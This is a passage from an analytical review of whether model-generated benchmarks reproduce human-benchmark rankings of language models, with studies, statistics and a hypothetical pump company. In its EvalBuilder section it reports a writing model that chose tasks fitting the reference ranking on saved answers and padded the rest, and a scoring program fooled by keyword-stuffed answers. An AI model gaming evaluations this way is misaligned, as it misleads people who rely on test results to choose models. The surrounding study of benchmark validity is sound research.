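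### How human were the human questions?

Llama-4-Maverick reworded most of Majurski and Matuszek's human-written questions and added wrong options where they were missing. For instance, "What day was the game played on?" makes no sense without its passage, so Llama-4-Maverick rewrote it as a question about the date Super Bowl 50 took place at Levi's Stadium in Santa Clara, California. Such a change keeps little of the human question except the choice of what to ask about.

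Llama-4-Maverick was also the best writing model for multiple choice. Its generated questions may have matched the "human" ones so well partly because it had written much of both. To check this, Majurski and Matuszek had Gemma-3-27B and o4-mini rewrite the human questions as well, and repeated the comparison on six of the 12 datasets. Llama-4-Maverick's multiple-choice questions reached a rho of 0.97 against its own rewriting, 0.95 against Gemma's and 0.98 against o4-mini's, so its success doesn't seem to depend on having rewritten the human questions itself. (The open-ended ensemble reached about 0.9 in this check, but the smaller selection of datasets means that this can't be compared with the 0.61 for all 12.)

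The check doesn't show whether rewriting by a model, whichever model it is, brings human questions closer to generated ones, because a model edited all three versions. According to Majurski and Matuszek, the creators of two of the datasets, SecQA and PubMedQA, had already used some synthetic data.

Their second experiment avoids most of these problems. They used gpt-oss-120b to generate questions from six free textbooks, in biology, chemistry, computer science, mathematics, physics and psychology, and compared the results with the same six subjects in MMLU-Pro. Rho was 0.83 and Pearson's r was 0.78. This is lower than the multiple-choice ensemble's 0.91 but arguably better evidence, because nobody matched the textbooks to the examination topic by topic.

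Majurski and Matuszek also read 120 of the textbook questions themselves, 20 from each subject, and found 111 fully accurate. The other 7.5% were faulty, the same share as in BenchMaker. All 20 biology questions were correct. One mathematics question asked for an equation with a certain property and gave a single example as the answer, although many equations have that property, so a model that produced a different valid equation could lose the point.

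The textbook fully supported only 104 of the 120 questions. In physics, 19 of the 20 answers were right but only 14 were fully supported, usually because the writing model had added correct facts from its own knowledge. That is harmless in a general physics test. It would be more serious for the pump company, because a fact that is true of pumps in general may not be true of its products.

### Documents written from subject labels

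Bommarito's SHELF, published in September 2026, tests whether rankings hold when models write the documents as well. Bommarito compared the rankings from SHELF's 62,899 generated documents with those from two human-written collections: 3,016 passages from Project Gutenberg, and 4,924 English records in LCSHBench from the catalogues of Harvard, Columbia and Princeton.

The panel consists mostly of embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can compare it with other texts. They can't write answers. Bommarito counts 24 in the comparison, including simple methods based on word counts. The largest has 596 million parameters, far fewer than a typical chatbot. SHELF is therefore good evidence for choosing an embedding model, but only indirect evidence for choosing an assistant.

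In the main task, a simple classifier uses each model's numbers to assign a document to one of 21 subjects. SHELF's ranking of the models had a rho of 0.870 with the Gutenberg ranking and 0.765 with the LCSHBench ranking. The rankings from Gutenberg and LCSHBench, the two human collections, had a rho of 0.958 with each other. SHELF ordered 88% of model pairs the same way as Gutenberg and 82% the same way as LCSHBench, while the two human collections agreed on 92%.

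The two human collections agree closely even though book passages and catalogue records are very different kinds of text, so their agreement sets a demanding standard. SHELF seems to fall somewhat short of it, but the difference could be due to chance because the 95% intervals overlap. They run from 0.61 to 0.98 for SHELF's agreement with Gutenberg, from 0.43 to 0.96 for its agreement with LCSHBench, and from 0.86 to 0.99 for the agreement between the two human collections.

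Bommarito then extended the comparison to three more tasks that use the same subject labels: finding documents on the same subject, sorting documents into groups, and deciding whether two documents share a subject. Before running them, he set the rule that in at least three of the four tasks, rho had to be 0.6 or higher with both human collections, and its interval had to lie above zero. All four tasks met these conditions.

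| Task | Rho with Gutenberg | Rho with LCSHBench |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.870 | 0.765 |
| Retrieval | 0.813 | 0.898 |
| Grouping | 0.916 | 0.950 |
| Pairs | 0.907 | 0.942 |

Bommarito fixed the rule in advance, so he couldn't pick a convenient threshold afterwards, at least for the three new tasks, but he already knew the classification results for a smaller panel. The threshold is also fairly low, and as Bommarito says, the four tasks are not independent confirmations, because they share documents, labels and models.

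The agreement again comes partly from the range of ability among the models tested. When Bommarito removed three weak models, all eight comparisons still passed, but the lowest rho, for classification against LCSHBench, fell to 0.655, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.93. The best 12 models on SHELF's subject task score within 0.046 of each other, so the benchmark is much less useful for choosing among them than the overall figures suggest.

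Absolute scores were much higher on SHELF, which is generated, than on the two human-written collections. The 21 models in Bommarito's comparison had an average macro-F1 of 0.80 on SHELF, 0.43 on Gutenberg and 0.52 on LCSHBench. He also trained a word-count classifier on each collection and tested it on the others. The one trained on SHELF scored 0.88 on SHELF but 0.32 on Gutenberg. The one trained on Gutenberg scored just 0.21 on LCSHBench, although people wrote both, so generated text is not the only reason that classifiers did poorly on other collections.

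Little of the agreement between collections comes from models spotting the same telltale label words. When Bommarito deleted those words, SHELF's rho fell from 0.870 to 0.831 with Gutenberg and from 0.765 to 0.748 with LCSHBench. As a control, he deleted the same number of random words from the same documents, and the order of the models stayed the same. In a separate trial with four language models, he found that models had no consistent advantage on documents written by their own family.

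SHELF also has a floor effect. When the models had to group documents by geographical region, the best score was 0.0068 on a scale where 0 is chance. With scores this low, the order of the models is mostly noise, and Bommarito advises against using the task to compare them. The external comparison covers only subject labels, so it doesn't show that SHELF's rankings by genre, audience or style would match human ones.

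A rank correlation can be misleading before all the models have been tested. Bommarito compared model rankings on SHELF's subject and genre tasks and found a rho of 0.450 after nine models and 0.815 after all 24. The first nine were small, cheap models, so there was less difference between them to detect. Both tasks belong to SHELF, so the increase isn't evidence about agreement with human data, but the same thing could happen in any comparison that starts with the cheapest models.

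### Generated prompts and people's preferences

When a task has no single correct answer, the usual human reference is a ranking based on people's opinions of the replies. In *Zero-shot Benchmarking*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 500 prompts for each task and then grade the replies on a six-point scale. They compared the rankings of up to 22 models with those from Chatbot Arena's user votes. In English, Chinese, French and Korean, the two rankings agreed on the order of between 84% and 86% of model pairs. For translation, where the reference was a ranking by professional translators, the figure was 79%.

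These figures measure the prompts and the judge model together. To separate their effects, Pombal and colleagues used the same judge with 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena users, machine-translated where necessary. Pairwise accuracy was 90% in English and Chinese and 92% in Korean, 5 to 8 points higher than with the generated prompts. In French, it was slightly lower. The human prompts had an advantage because they came from the same source as the reference ranking, so using generated prompts may reduce accuracy by less than these gaps.

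Changing the judge affected accuracy more than changing the model that wrote the prompts. With Claude in both roles, accuracy in English was 85%. It fell to 78% when a small Qwen model with 7 billion parameters wrote the prompts, and to 70% when the same model judged the replies.

The variety of the prompts mattered too. Specifying attributes such as subtopic, difficulty, length and the writer's background, rather than only a topic, could add more than 6 points, while going from 100 to 500 prompts added only about 2.5. That is encouraging for anyone who wants a small test, but telling similarly ranked models apart would still take far more than 100 prompts.

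*AutoBench* (Loi, Muià and colleagues, 2025) has no separate judge. Twelve open models took turns writing tasks, and all of them answered the tasks and graded one another's answers. After 40 tasks, the ranking had a rho of 0.78 with MMLU-Pro and 0.63 with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. With only the strongest of the 12 models as judge, the correlations fell to 0.61 and 0.59. The comparison favours a group of judges, although the exact values are uncertain with so few tasks and models.

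### Replacing long programming tasks

Generated tests did much worse in EvalBuilder, where Zhu and colleagues had language models write cheap replacements for two expensive benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1. The latter has 89 tasks that a model must carry out by typing commands into a computer.

Zhu and colleagues gave each of five writing models up to 16 hours to produce about 50 new tasks and a program to score the answers. Each writing model had access to the seven visible models' reference scores and records of how they had worked. It could test its tasks on those seven any number of times and revise both the tasks and the scoring program. Zhu and colleagues then collected new answers from all ten models, including the three hidden ones, and scored them with the submitted program.

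The table gives the percentage of pairs in the right order, for all pairs and for those that include a hidden model. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Writing model | Terminal-Bench: all pairs | Terminal-Bench: with hidden models | Terminal-Bench: rho | SWE-bench: all pairs | SWE-bench: with hidden models | SWE-bench: rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 48.9 | 58.3 | 0.042 | 57.1 | 59.1 | 0.190 |
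| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.2 | 58.3 | 0.297 | 40.5 | 13.6 | -0.193 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.4 | 33.3 | -0.176 | 42.9 | 31.8 | 0.137 |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.7 | 41.7 | -0.055 | 61.9 | 68.2 | 0.288 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.9 | 75.0 | 0.467 | 59.5 | 68.2 | 0.588 |

Most of these tests would have been useless for choosing a model. Five of the ten ordered fewer than half of the pairs correctly, and the average was 53%. The highest rho was 0.588, below the 0.648 required for significance with a panel of ten. Zhu and colleagues describe the models' ability to write tests as promising but limited.

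The tests had trouble ranking even the seven visible models. Averaged over the ten tests, they ordered 56% of the pairs among visible models correctly, compared with 51% of the pairs that included a hidden one. Overfitting to the visible models therefore doesn't fully explain the errors, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro's test for SWE-bench is a clear case of it. Several tests were fitted to the particular answers that the writing model had collected, and the fit disappeared when the same models gave new answers.

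When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote its test for SWE-bench, it first found nine tasks on which the visible models' scores happened to follow the reference order. Nine were too few to submit, so it added 31 tasks on which all of those models scored the same. This 40-task version ordered 90% of the pairs of visible models correctly. The final version, with 50 tasks, did equally well on the saved answers but ordered only 55% of pairs correctly on fresh ones. Few of the tasks can have affected the order.

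Ceiling effects were common too. While working on its SWE-bench test, Claude Opus 4.7 found that every visible model got full marks on 42 of its 50 tasks. In six of the ten finished tests, the scores were less than half as spread out as on the reference benchmark.

The scoring programs also had faults. GPT-5.4's program for Terminal-Bench had rules for only some of its tasks. One task without rules asked for code to merge overlapping intervals, and all ten models received 0.1 for it regardless of their answers. The program that GPT-5.4 wrote during its SWE-bench work relied on keywords and answer length, so it gave high scores to answers made up of the expected keywords, a function that did nothing, and padding. Reading the questions would not have revealed either fault, but a tester can find such faults by submitting a few deliberately bad answers and checking whether they fail.

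### What the closest matches have in common

The benchmarks that came closest to human rankings were tested on models that differed widely in ability. Majurski and Matuszek's panel ranged from a 3-billion-parameter model to GPT-4.1, and scores in SHELF's subject task ran from 0.67 to 0.89. EvalBuilder's ten candidates, by contrast, were all strong models from 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's SWE-bench test ordered most pairs of them incorrectly with an average error of only 3 points, so many of the real gaps between them must have been a few points or less.

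BenchMaker and SHELF also had plenty of items that separated the models. BenchMaker produced 500 questions for each subject, and SHELF's subject test used 12,504 documents. EvalBuilder's tests had only 40 to 65 tasks, and many of those gave every model nearly the same score.

Scoring was simpler as well. A subject label or an option letter is easy to score correctly, whereas EvalBuilder's writing models had to program their own scoring. Majurski and Matuszek's lower agreement on open-ended questions fits this pattern, although long questions may also have lowered it. *Zero-shot Benchmarking* is a partial exception. It graded free replies and still ordered about 85% of the pairs correctly, but it needed a strong judge.

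Finally, the generated items in BenchMaker and SHELF resembled the human-written ones in form. Both the originals and the replacements were multiple-choice questions in BenchMaker and labelled texts in SHELF. EvalBuilder's writing models, by contrast, replaced hours of work in a software project with short exercises that a model answers in one reply. Human-written exercises of that kind might have failed too.

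EvalBuilder differs from the others in all of these respects, so its results can't show which one matters most. The pump company's questions are short and its manuals supply the answers, which favours a generated test. However, its four serious candidates score within a few points of each other, and none of the high correlations above comes from a set of models this closely matched.

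## Which tasks keep the order of models, and which lose it?

In 2024, Maheshwari and colleagues concluded that synthetic benchmarks work well for simple tasks, such as recognising what a customer wants, and less well for complex ones, such as finding every name in a text. Later results fit this pattern poorly, so testers may not be able to use a task's complexity to predict whether generated data will do.

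### Three tasks in 2024

Maheshwari and colleagues generated test data with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two Llama-3 models and two Mixtral models, then tested the same six models on it. They also sampled 200 test examples from each of six human-written datasets, two for each of three tasks.

- In intent detection, a model picks the purpose of a request from a fixed list. SNIPS has 7 purposes and ATIS, a set of flight enquiries, has 17.
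- In text similarity, a model rates how close two sentences are in meaning. The sentences come from news headlines and tweets.
- In named entity recognition, a model marks the names in a text and gives each a type, such as politician or political party. The texts are about literature and politics.

The models that wrote the test items saw a description of the task and a few real examples. The models under test saw no examples. Named entity recognition has three scores. Strict F1 requires the exact boundaries of a name, partial F1 also gives credit for an overlap, and a third score covers the entity's type. A model that marks only "Merkel" in "Angela Merkel" gets no credit under strict F1 but can still earn some under the other two scores.

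The table compares the human ranking with the ranking by each model's average score over the six generated versions.

| Task | Dataset | Rho |
|---|---|---|
| Intent detection | SNIPS | 0.94 on precision, recall and F1 |
| Intent detection | ATIS | 0.89 on precision and recall, 0.94 on F1 |
| Text similarity | Headlines | 0.83 on both measures |
| Text similarity | Tweets | 0.83 and 0.94 |
| Named entities | Literature | 0.77 strict, 0.60 partial, 0.77 type |
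| Named entities | Politics | 0.71 strict, 0.20 partial, 0.94 type |

Intent detection kept the order of models best, even where the scores were badly off. On ATIS, the typical error in F1 was about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only two adjacent models swapped places between the two rankings.

The paper says agreement fell most on partial F1 and entity type, but its table supports this only for partial F1. In the political texts, entity type has the highest rho of the three scores, and in the literary texts it ties with strict F1. The results for the six writing models taken separately give a little support to the claim about entity type, since their average rho in the literary texts is 0.73 for entity type and 0.79 for strict F1.

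Text similarity also fits the rule less well than the averages suggest. When a single model writes the benchmark, 28 of the 36 correlations for intent detection reach 0.886, the threshold for significance when six models are ranked, compared with 6 of 24 for text similarity and 5 of 36 for named entities. Maheshwari and colleagues suggest that named entities are harder because a model has to mark several stretches of text, while the other tasks need one prediction. But text similarity also needs only one prediction, and its share of significant correlations is closer to that of named entities than to that of intent detection.

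All of these figures are uncertain because they come from only six models. A standard approximation, which is rough for so small a panel, gives a 95% interval of about -0.7 to 0.9 for a rho of 0.20, and about 0.5 to 0.99 for a rho of 0.94. The panel is too small to establish the contrast between partial F1 and entity type.

A newer study of named entities found much closer agreement, although it generated only the labels. In *On-Device Named-Entity Recognition*, Chaganti (2026) had three large language models label 93 real news articles and kept the names that at least two of them marked. People then corrected these labels, and Chaganti scored nine systems against both versions.

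The corrected labels raised the scores of the three specialised encoders (small models that classify stretches of text directly) by 0.03 to 0.04 and lowered those of the five generative models by 0.01 to 0.03. Only one of the 36 pairs of systems changed places, giving a rank correlation (rho) of 0.98, although Chaganti describes this as a flip in the ranking. The same shift could have reordered systems with closer scores, but these scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.68. The comparison is also biased towards agreement, because the annotators started from the generated labels and kept 98.7% of them unchanged.

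### Rewriting two reading tests

Gill and colleagues chose two tests that require more than finding a phrase in a passage. DROP questions involve counting, arithmetic or comparison, such as working out how much more one painting sold for than another. CondaQA questions require inferring what follows from a negated statement.

Both tests have contrast sets, which are groups of nearly identical items with different correct answers. In one CondaQA passage, a man loses nearly all his possessions but keeps a guitar and a car. In an edited version, he loses the guitar too, so the answer to whether he could still play it changes from yes to no. A model that gives the same answer regardless of the passage gets only one version right.

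A full CondaQA bundle asks the same question about four versions of a passage: the original, one that words the negation differently, one that changes what is negated, and one that removes the negation. Full-bundle consistency is the share of bundles in which a model gets all four right. People score 81.6%. DROP has a similar measure, which requires a model to correctly answer both a question and a variant that adds a reasoning step.

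To regenerate the tests, Gill and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo the original Wikipedia passages. The instructions written for crowdworkers worked poorly as prompts. In samples of 16, at most a quarter of the CondaQA questions followed the guidelines. They got better results by breaking the work into small steps, having the model write eight questions per passage, and keeping the first one that passed a series of automatic checks. One check rejected questions that merely restated the negation, and another rejected those that needed outside knowledge.

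In the final samples of 100 or more, one of the researchers judged 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid. For the edits, the share judged valid ranged from 65% for adding a reasoning step to 98% for removing a negation. The prompt behind the 88.7% figure for DROP had reached 100% on 16 questions, so checking only a dozen or so can overstate how many are valid.

They also asked 16 language-technology researchers to compare generated and human-written items without telling them which was which. In most categories, the researchers preferred the generated version slightly more often. On CondaQA questions, the percentages correspond to 11 wins for the generated question, 10 for the human one and 10 ties. For DROP's extra reasoning steps, the researchers preferred the human version. The preference for generated items looks much stronger, 53% to 20% on CondaQA questions,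 if one counts only cases where both the researcher and one of the authors considered the generated question valid. But that comparison favors the generated questions, because it removes bad generated questions and keeps bad human ones.

Language models also seem to rate generated problems above human-written ones. In *CHIMERA* (2026), two judge models ranked mathematics and physics problems for clarity, soundness and depth of reasoning. On average, both gave higher scores to problems written by GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro than to problems from Humanity's Last Exam.

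### What happened to the rankings

To compare difficulty, Gill and colleagues kept only generated items that one of them had found valid and that at least two of three paid annotators answered the same way. The generated versions were still mostly easier, with higher scores in 29 of 35 comparisons across all measures and models. The table shows the three most important measures, in per cent.

| Model | DROP F1, human | DROP F1, generated | CondaQA accuracy, human | CondaQA accuracy, generated | CondaQA full bundles, human | CondaQA full bundles, generated |
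|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 59.3 | 81.8 | 76.7 | 79.7 | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 84.8 | 69.8 | 84.1 | 37.2 | 47.7 |
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 90.9 | 72.4 | 83.1 | 41.9 | 52.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.5 | 74.6 | 81.0 | 81.4 | 51.2 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 | 76.3 | 39.5 | 38.6 |

On DROP, scores rose by 17 to 24 points, but the order of the five models stayed the same. On CondaQA accuracy, tau was -0.20, slightly below the average of 0 for unrelated rankings. On full bundles, tau was about -0.3, and Llama-3.3 fell from first place to last.

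Gill and colleagues conclude that synthetic benchmarks can't yet reliably replace human ones, even just to compare models. Their CondaQA samples are too small to support such a general conclusion. The generated version had 59 questions about original passages and 44 full bundles. Four of the five models answered between 45 and 49 of the 59 questions correctly, so a difference of a couple of questions could change their order. The fifth, GPT-4o, scored 84.1%, which isn't possible on 59 questions, since 49 correct answers would be 83.1% and 50 would be 84.7%. That score does match 37 out of 44, so it may come from the smaller set of full bundles. If so, GPT-4o's jump from last place to first is based partly on comparing scores from different questions.

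The ranking on the human-written version is uncertain too. With about 60 questions, a score near 75% has a standard error of nearly 6 points. The five models' scores have a standard deviation of less than 5 points, a spread that five equally good models could easily have produced. Llama-3.3's change on full bundles is larger: it led o3-mini by 9 points on the human-written version and trailed by 16 on the generated one. By the simple formula, that 25-point swing is about 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of about 2, even though it is the most striking of many comparisons.

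A second run, in the paper's appendix, weakens the case further. The models answered questions about each passage in a separate chat, instead of covering all four passages of a bundle in one chat as in the main experiment. Llama-3.3 no longer fell from first to last on full bundles, and tau between the human and generated rankings rose to about 0.5. The rankings by accuracy on single passages still did not agree, with a tau of about -0.2, but now only two questions separated the best and worst models on the generated version.

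The human-written questions were asked in one chat in one run and in separate chats in the other, and the tau between the two accuracy rankings of the five models was only about 0.3. Because this change in procedure alters the ranking so much, a poor match between rankings from human-written and generated questions is weak evidence that the difference comes from who wrote the questions.

The human-written DROP questions in the comparison were unusually hard, because Gill and colleagues could only use questions that had a variant written by the contrast set's creators. GPT-4o scored 61.7% on them but 83.1% on 1,000 ordinary DROP questions, close to its 84.8% on the generated version. The generated questions may therefore be no easier than typical DROP questions, at least for GPT-4o. The preserved order is also partly luck, since GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 scored within 4 points of one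 another on the human version.

### Complexity and difficulty

These results contradict the idea that simple tasks transfer and complex ones do not. DROP kept the order of models and CondaQA lost it, even though DROP often requires several steps of arithmetic and most CondaQA answers are "yes", "no" or "don't know". The models also did worse on the human version of DROP than on CondaQA. In SHELF, Bommarito found the lowest agreement with library records on classification, arguably the simplest of the four subject tasks. In the political texts of Maheshwari and colleagues, the highest and lowest values of rho for named entities come from different ways of scoring the same task.

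Difficulty, meaning how often models fail, may explain why some tasks lose the order better than complexity does. Very easy questions clearly make models harder to rank, as Majurski and Matuszek found when every model scored near 100% on questions written by GPT-4.1-mini. When scores are below that ceiling, a change in difficulty need not affect the order. DROP shows this, and so does SHELF, where every model scored between 0.60 and 0.70 lower on identifying a document's genre than on identifying its subject, but the order of the models was similar on both tasks.

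A change in difficulty matters more when it helps some models more than others. In *STELLAR-E*, Sordo, Du and colleagues (2026) generated test questions in several languages and compared them with existing benchmarks. Scores averaged 5.7% higher on the generated sets, and the real data were harder, especially for small models. If the pump company is deciding whether a cheap small model is good enough, generated questions could make that model look closer to the best candidate than it is.

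Making generated questions harder is not straightforward either. Sordo and colleagues have one model rephrase the questions and keep those that another model rates as difficult, but such ratings can be wrong. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each wrote flawed answers to the same questions to test whether judge models would notice the flaws. A model rated the flaws in the two sets as almost equally subtle on average (3.82 and 3.88), but the judges' scores were about 18 points lower on Claude's set.

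Using a stronger writing model doesn't guarantee harder questions. *EpiQAL* (2026) is a generated test on infectious disease research, and models score close to the maximum on one part of it. When a stronger model rewrote a sample of that part, the average score, if anything, went up. The paper attributes this to the questions mainly testing recall of facts, which they still do when a stronger model writes them.

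### Scores that depend on several answers

Full-bundle consistency requires four correct answers in a row, and it is natural to suspect that such scores are fragile. If a model answers each of k linked questions correctly with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, then

consistency = p^k

When a model must answer all four questions in a bundle correctly, a model with 80% accuracy on single questions gets 41% of bundles right, and one with 85% accuracy gets 52%. The lead grows from 5 points to 11, but the order stays the same. If the generated questions favour one of the models, that advantage grows as well.

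The order can change when mistakes are not independent. Suppose model A answers 80% of the questions correctly and makes all its mistakes in the same fifth of the bundles, so its consistency is also 80%. Model B answers 85% correctly, but its mistakes are scattered, so its consistency is only 52%. Consistency depends on where the mistakes fall as well as how many there are, and generated edits may change where they fall.

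This effect can be large on human data. When Llama-3.3 received the passages in separate chats, its accuracy on the original passages rose slightly, from 81.0% to 83.1%, but its full-bundle consistency fell from 51.2% to 27.9%. Receiving the four passages together had apparently helped it answer consistently.

However, linked scoring doesn't always change the ranking. On DROP's pairs of questions, the human and generated versions ordered eight of the nine untied pairs of models the same way. The order also hardly changed on Chaganti's articles, which contained about 19 names each. The partial F1 result in the political texts is harder to explain, because partial F1 is more forgiving than strict F1. Partial credit may bring the models' scores closer together, which would make their order easier to change, but this can't be checked because Maheshwari and colleagues report the gaps and correlations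 rather than each model's scores.

### Lost human variety

Gill and colleagues suspect that generated items follow regular patterns or lack the creativity of human ones. Human-written CondaQA questions averaged 27 words, and generated ones averaged 18. One crowdworker asked whether the passage's description of the volcano Pinatubo implied that it was fairly low or lacked the usual cone shape. GPT-4 Turbo generated a question about whether the volcano would have been a main attraction on a geological tour before its 1991 eruption. According to the passage, few people had heard of the volcano, so the generated question is much closer to the text.

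These human questions were longer and harder, while Majurski and Matuszek found that long generated questions were easier. Both can be true if extra words add conditions to reason about in a crowdworker's question but give hints in a generated one. A tester therefore can't fix the problem just by asking for longer or shorter questions.

*RealMath-Eval* has the most direct evidence on variety. It contains 224 answers by high-school students to 14 mathematics problems, and 224 answers to the same problems by language models prompted to write like students. Experts graded both sets, and the paper compares their marks with those of four judge models.

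| Judge model | Exact matches, generated solutions | Exact matches, student solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.6% | 37.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 57.8% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.6% | 33.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.4% | 25.9% |

Only the top two changed places, and they differ negligibly on the student solutions. The loss of Gemini's 10-point lead matters more. Someone who tested the judges on generated solutions would have concluded that Gemini was clearly better than Qwen and might have paid extra for it.

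The students' mistakes were more diverse than the generated ones, which fell into a few predictable patterns. The students' next steps were also harder for a separate language model to predict. Imitating the students' style did not close the gap in the judges' accuracy. This suggests that the gap comes from the kinds of mistakes students make rather than their wording, although the study doesn't show that variety alone caused it.

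If the models that write tests leave out the same kinds of variety, their tests should agree with one another better than with human data. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in work-related questions in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*. They had GPT-5-mini play workers with different jobs and write requests those workers might make to a chatbot. For 20 work activities, they compared how ten models ranked on these requests and on real ones from public chat logs, using 50 requests per activity. The average rho was 0.67. Rankings from generated requests for two different groups of 20 activities agreed with each other more closely, at 0.86.

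The difference may come partly from a check that each generated request contained all the information needed to answer it. Real users often leave something out. A pump owner may write "it's making the noise again" without naming the pump model, and a test that excludes such messages can't show which assistant handles them best.

For the same reason, repeating a generated test with a second writing model isn't enough. *EpiQAL* did this with 13 models and found that their order mostly stayed the same, as did *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* with seven judge models. In *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a second model rewrote the notes in artificial patient records without changing the correct answers. Four models kept the same order on three of the four tasks, but not on retrieval, where their scores were close. These checks show that a ranking doesn't depend on one writing model's style, but all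 the versions could still differ from human data in the same way.

### Tasks that separate the models

The size of the gaps between models explains more of these results than complexity does. The five models spanned 24 points on the human version of DROP but 11 points in accuracy on CondaQA, with a similar number of questions. In Chaganti's study, the systems that were far apart stayed in order. The pairs that changed places there and in *RealMath-Eval* were close on at least one of the two versions.

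Wan and colleagues found that models differed most on generated requests that involved instructing or advising people, and least on those that involved checking information and maintaining records. All three activities for maintaining medical records, operational records or equipment inventories were among the fifth of activities with the smallest differences. They don't report whether agreement with real requests was also lower for those activities, but it probably was, because the differences between models were so small.

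The pump company's assistant would mostly advise people, which is a good sign for using a generated test. But all five candidates may be able to find a torque value in the manual, and they are more likely to differ in how well they diagnose a leak after a repair. A generated test made up mostly of questions about torque settings could therefore fail to rank them, even if the questions are valid.

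## How can agreement hold for a collection of documents and vanish for single documents?

Suppose the pump company surveys its customers and receives 1,000 written answers. It wants a language model to list the distinct complaints and mark which customers made each one, so that staff can call them back. The list describes the collection as a whole, while the call-backs depend on reading each answer correctly. A test on generated answers could rank the candidate models roughly correctly for listing the complaints, yet give a useless ranking for identifying who made them.

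Francis, Esnaashari and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute found this pattern when they ran 20 models on human and generated survey answers (*MIMDE*, 2024). The models' recall on the two datasets had a Pearson correlation of 0.71 for finding insights in the whole collection, but only 0.13 for assigning those insights to single answers. The models are old, and part of the result seems to come from failures that newer models may not share. Other causes lie in how the generated answers were labelled, and those could affect a test written today.

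### One task, two datasets

MIMDE stands for multi-insight multi-document extraction. An insight is a distinct point that one or more respondents make, such as "spare parts arrive too late". A model must first find the insights in a large set of answers, without being given a list of them or their number. It must then match each insight to the answers that express it.

For the human benchmark, more than 1,000 people answered five survey questions that combined multiple choice with free text. Three annotators marked the insights in each answer, and an insight counted as present if at least two marked it. The task is quite subjective, and all three annotators chose exactly the same insights for only 23% of the answers.

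The synthetic benchmark was built in the opposite order, from labels to answers. For each answer, the writing model received one to three insights to include, which became the labels, along with a persona to write as and some human answers as examples. For the pump survey, the model might be told to write as a retired farmer who thinks that parts arrive late and that the manual is hard to follow. Nobody checked whether the finished answers expressed the requested insights. The generated dataset cost about a twentieth as much as the human one, and Francis and colleagues expected it to be a good approximation.

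All 20 models used the same prompts and the same two steps:

1. In the extraction step, a model read the answers in batches and listed the insights. If the answers didn't fit into one prompt, it worked through them in chunks and merged its lists until a single list remained.
2. In the mapping step, the model received its own list together with a batch of answers and marked which insights applied to each answer.

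To score the lists, Francis and colleagues needed a way to recognise that "deliveries of spares are slow" and "spare parts arrive too late" are the same insight. They labelled 9,378 pairs of true and extracted insights by hand, found 1,254 matches, and tested 17 automatic methods on the pairs. GPT-4 agreed most closely with the human labels, with an F1 of 0.809, so they used it as the judge model for the rest of the study. Methods that compare letters or words did badly because they missed matches with different wording.

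Insight-level recall is the share of the true insights that appear on a model's list. The document-level score depends on whether the model assigned the right insights to each answer. Francis and colleagues averaged the insight-level scores over the five questions.

### Easier lists and harder answers

Extraction was easier on the generated answers, where most models' recall and precision were 0.1 to 0.2 higher than on the human answers. Francis and colleagues attribute this to the writing model expressing each insight more uniformly. They expected mapping to be easier too, but it was harder. Average recall at the document level fell from 0.31 on the human answers to 0.14 on the generated ones. They describe the generated scores as lower for all models and measures, but in their table Mistral-large and Phi-3.5-mini had higher recall on the generated answers, and several models had higher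 precision.

The table gives recall for six of the 20 models.

| Model | Insights, human | Insights, synthetic | Documents, human | Documents, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Command R+ | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Mistral-large | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
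| Phi-3-small | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.01 |

Choosing a model by its score on the synthetic benchmark would have sacrificed little performance at the first level, extraction. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best extraction F1 on the generated answers, and its 0.69 on the human answers was just below GPT-4's 0.72. It also had the best mapping F1 on the generated answers, but on the human answers it scored only 0.30, compared with GPT-4's 0.45. The whole panel averaged 0.29, so picking a model at random would have worked about as well.

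Francis and colleagues measured agreement with Pearson's r. The table shows their values alongside Spearman's rho, calculated from their published scores. The rho values are approximate because those scores have only two decimals and contain many ties.

| Measure | Insight level: r | Insight level: rho | Document level: r | Document level: rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.712 | 0.75 | 0.132 | 0.22 |
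| F1 | 0.796 | 0.40 | 0.001 | 0.18 |
| Precision | 0.864 | 0.76 | 0.065 | 0.27 |

The printed recall scores at the insight level give an r of 0.80, not the published 0.712, and rounding can't explain the difference. Leaving out Phi-3-small, which has the lowest recall on both datasets, happens to lower r to 0.71. For document-level recall, the printed scores give 0.14, close to the published 0.132. The contrast between the two levels holds with either set of values and is slightly larger with the recomputed ones.

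Francis and colleagues conclude that the two datasets are unrelated at the document level, which is a little too strong for a study of 20 models. The 95% interval for a correlation of 0.13 runs from about -0.33 to 0.54, so a moderate correlation remains possible. The interval for 0.71 runs from 0.39 to 0.88. Agreement was therefore probably worse at the document level, but the study can't show that it was absent.

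### Three weak models and a habit

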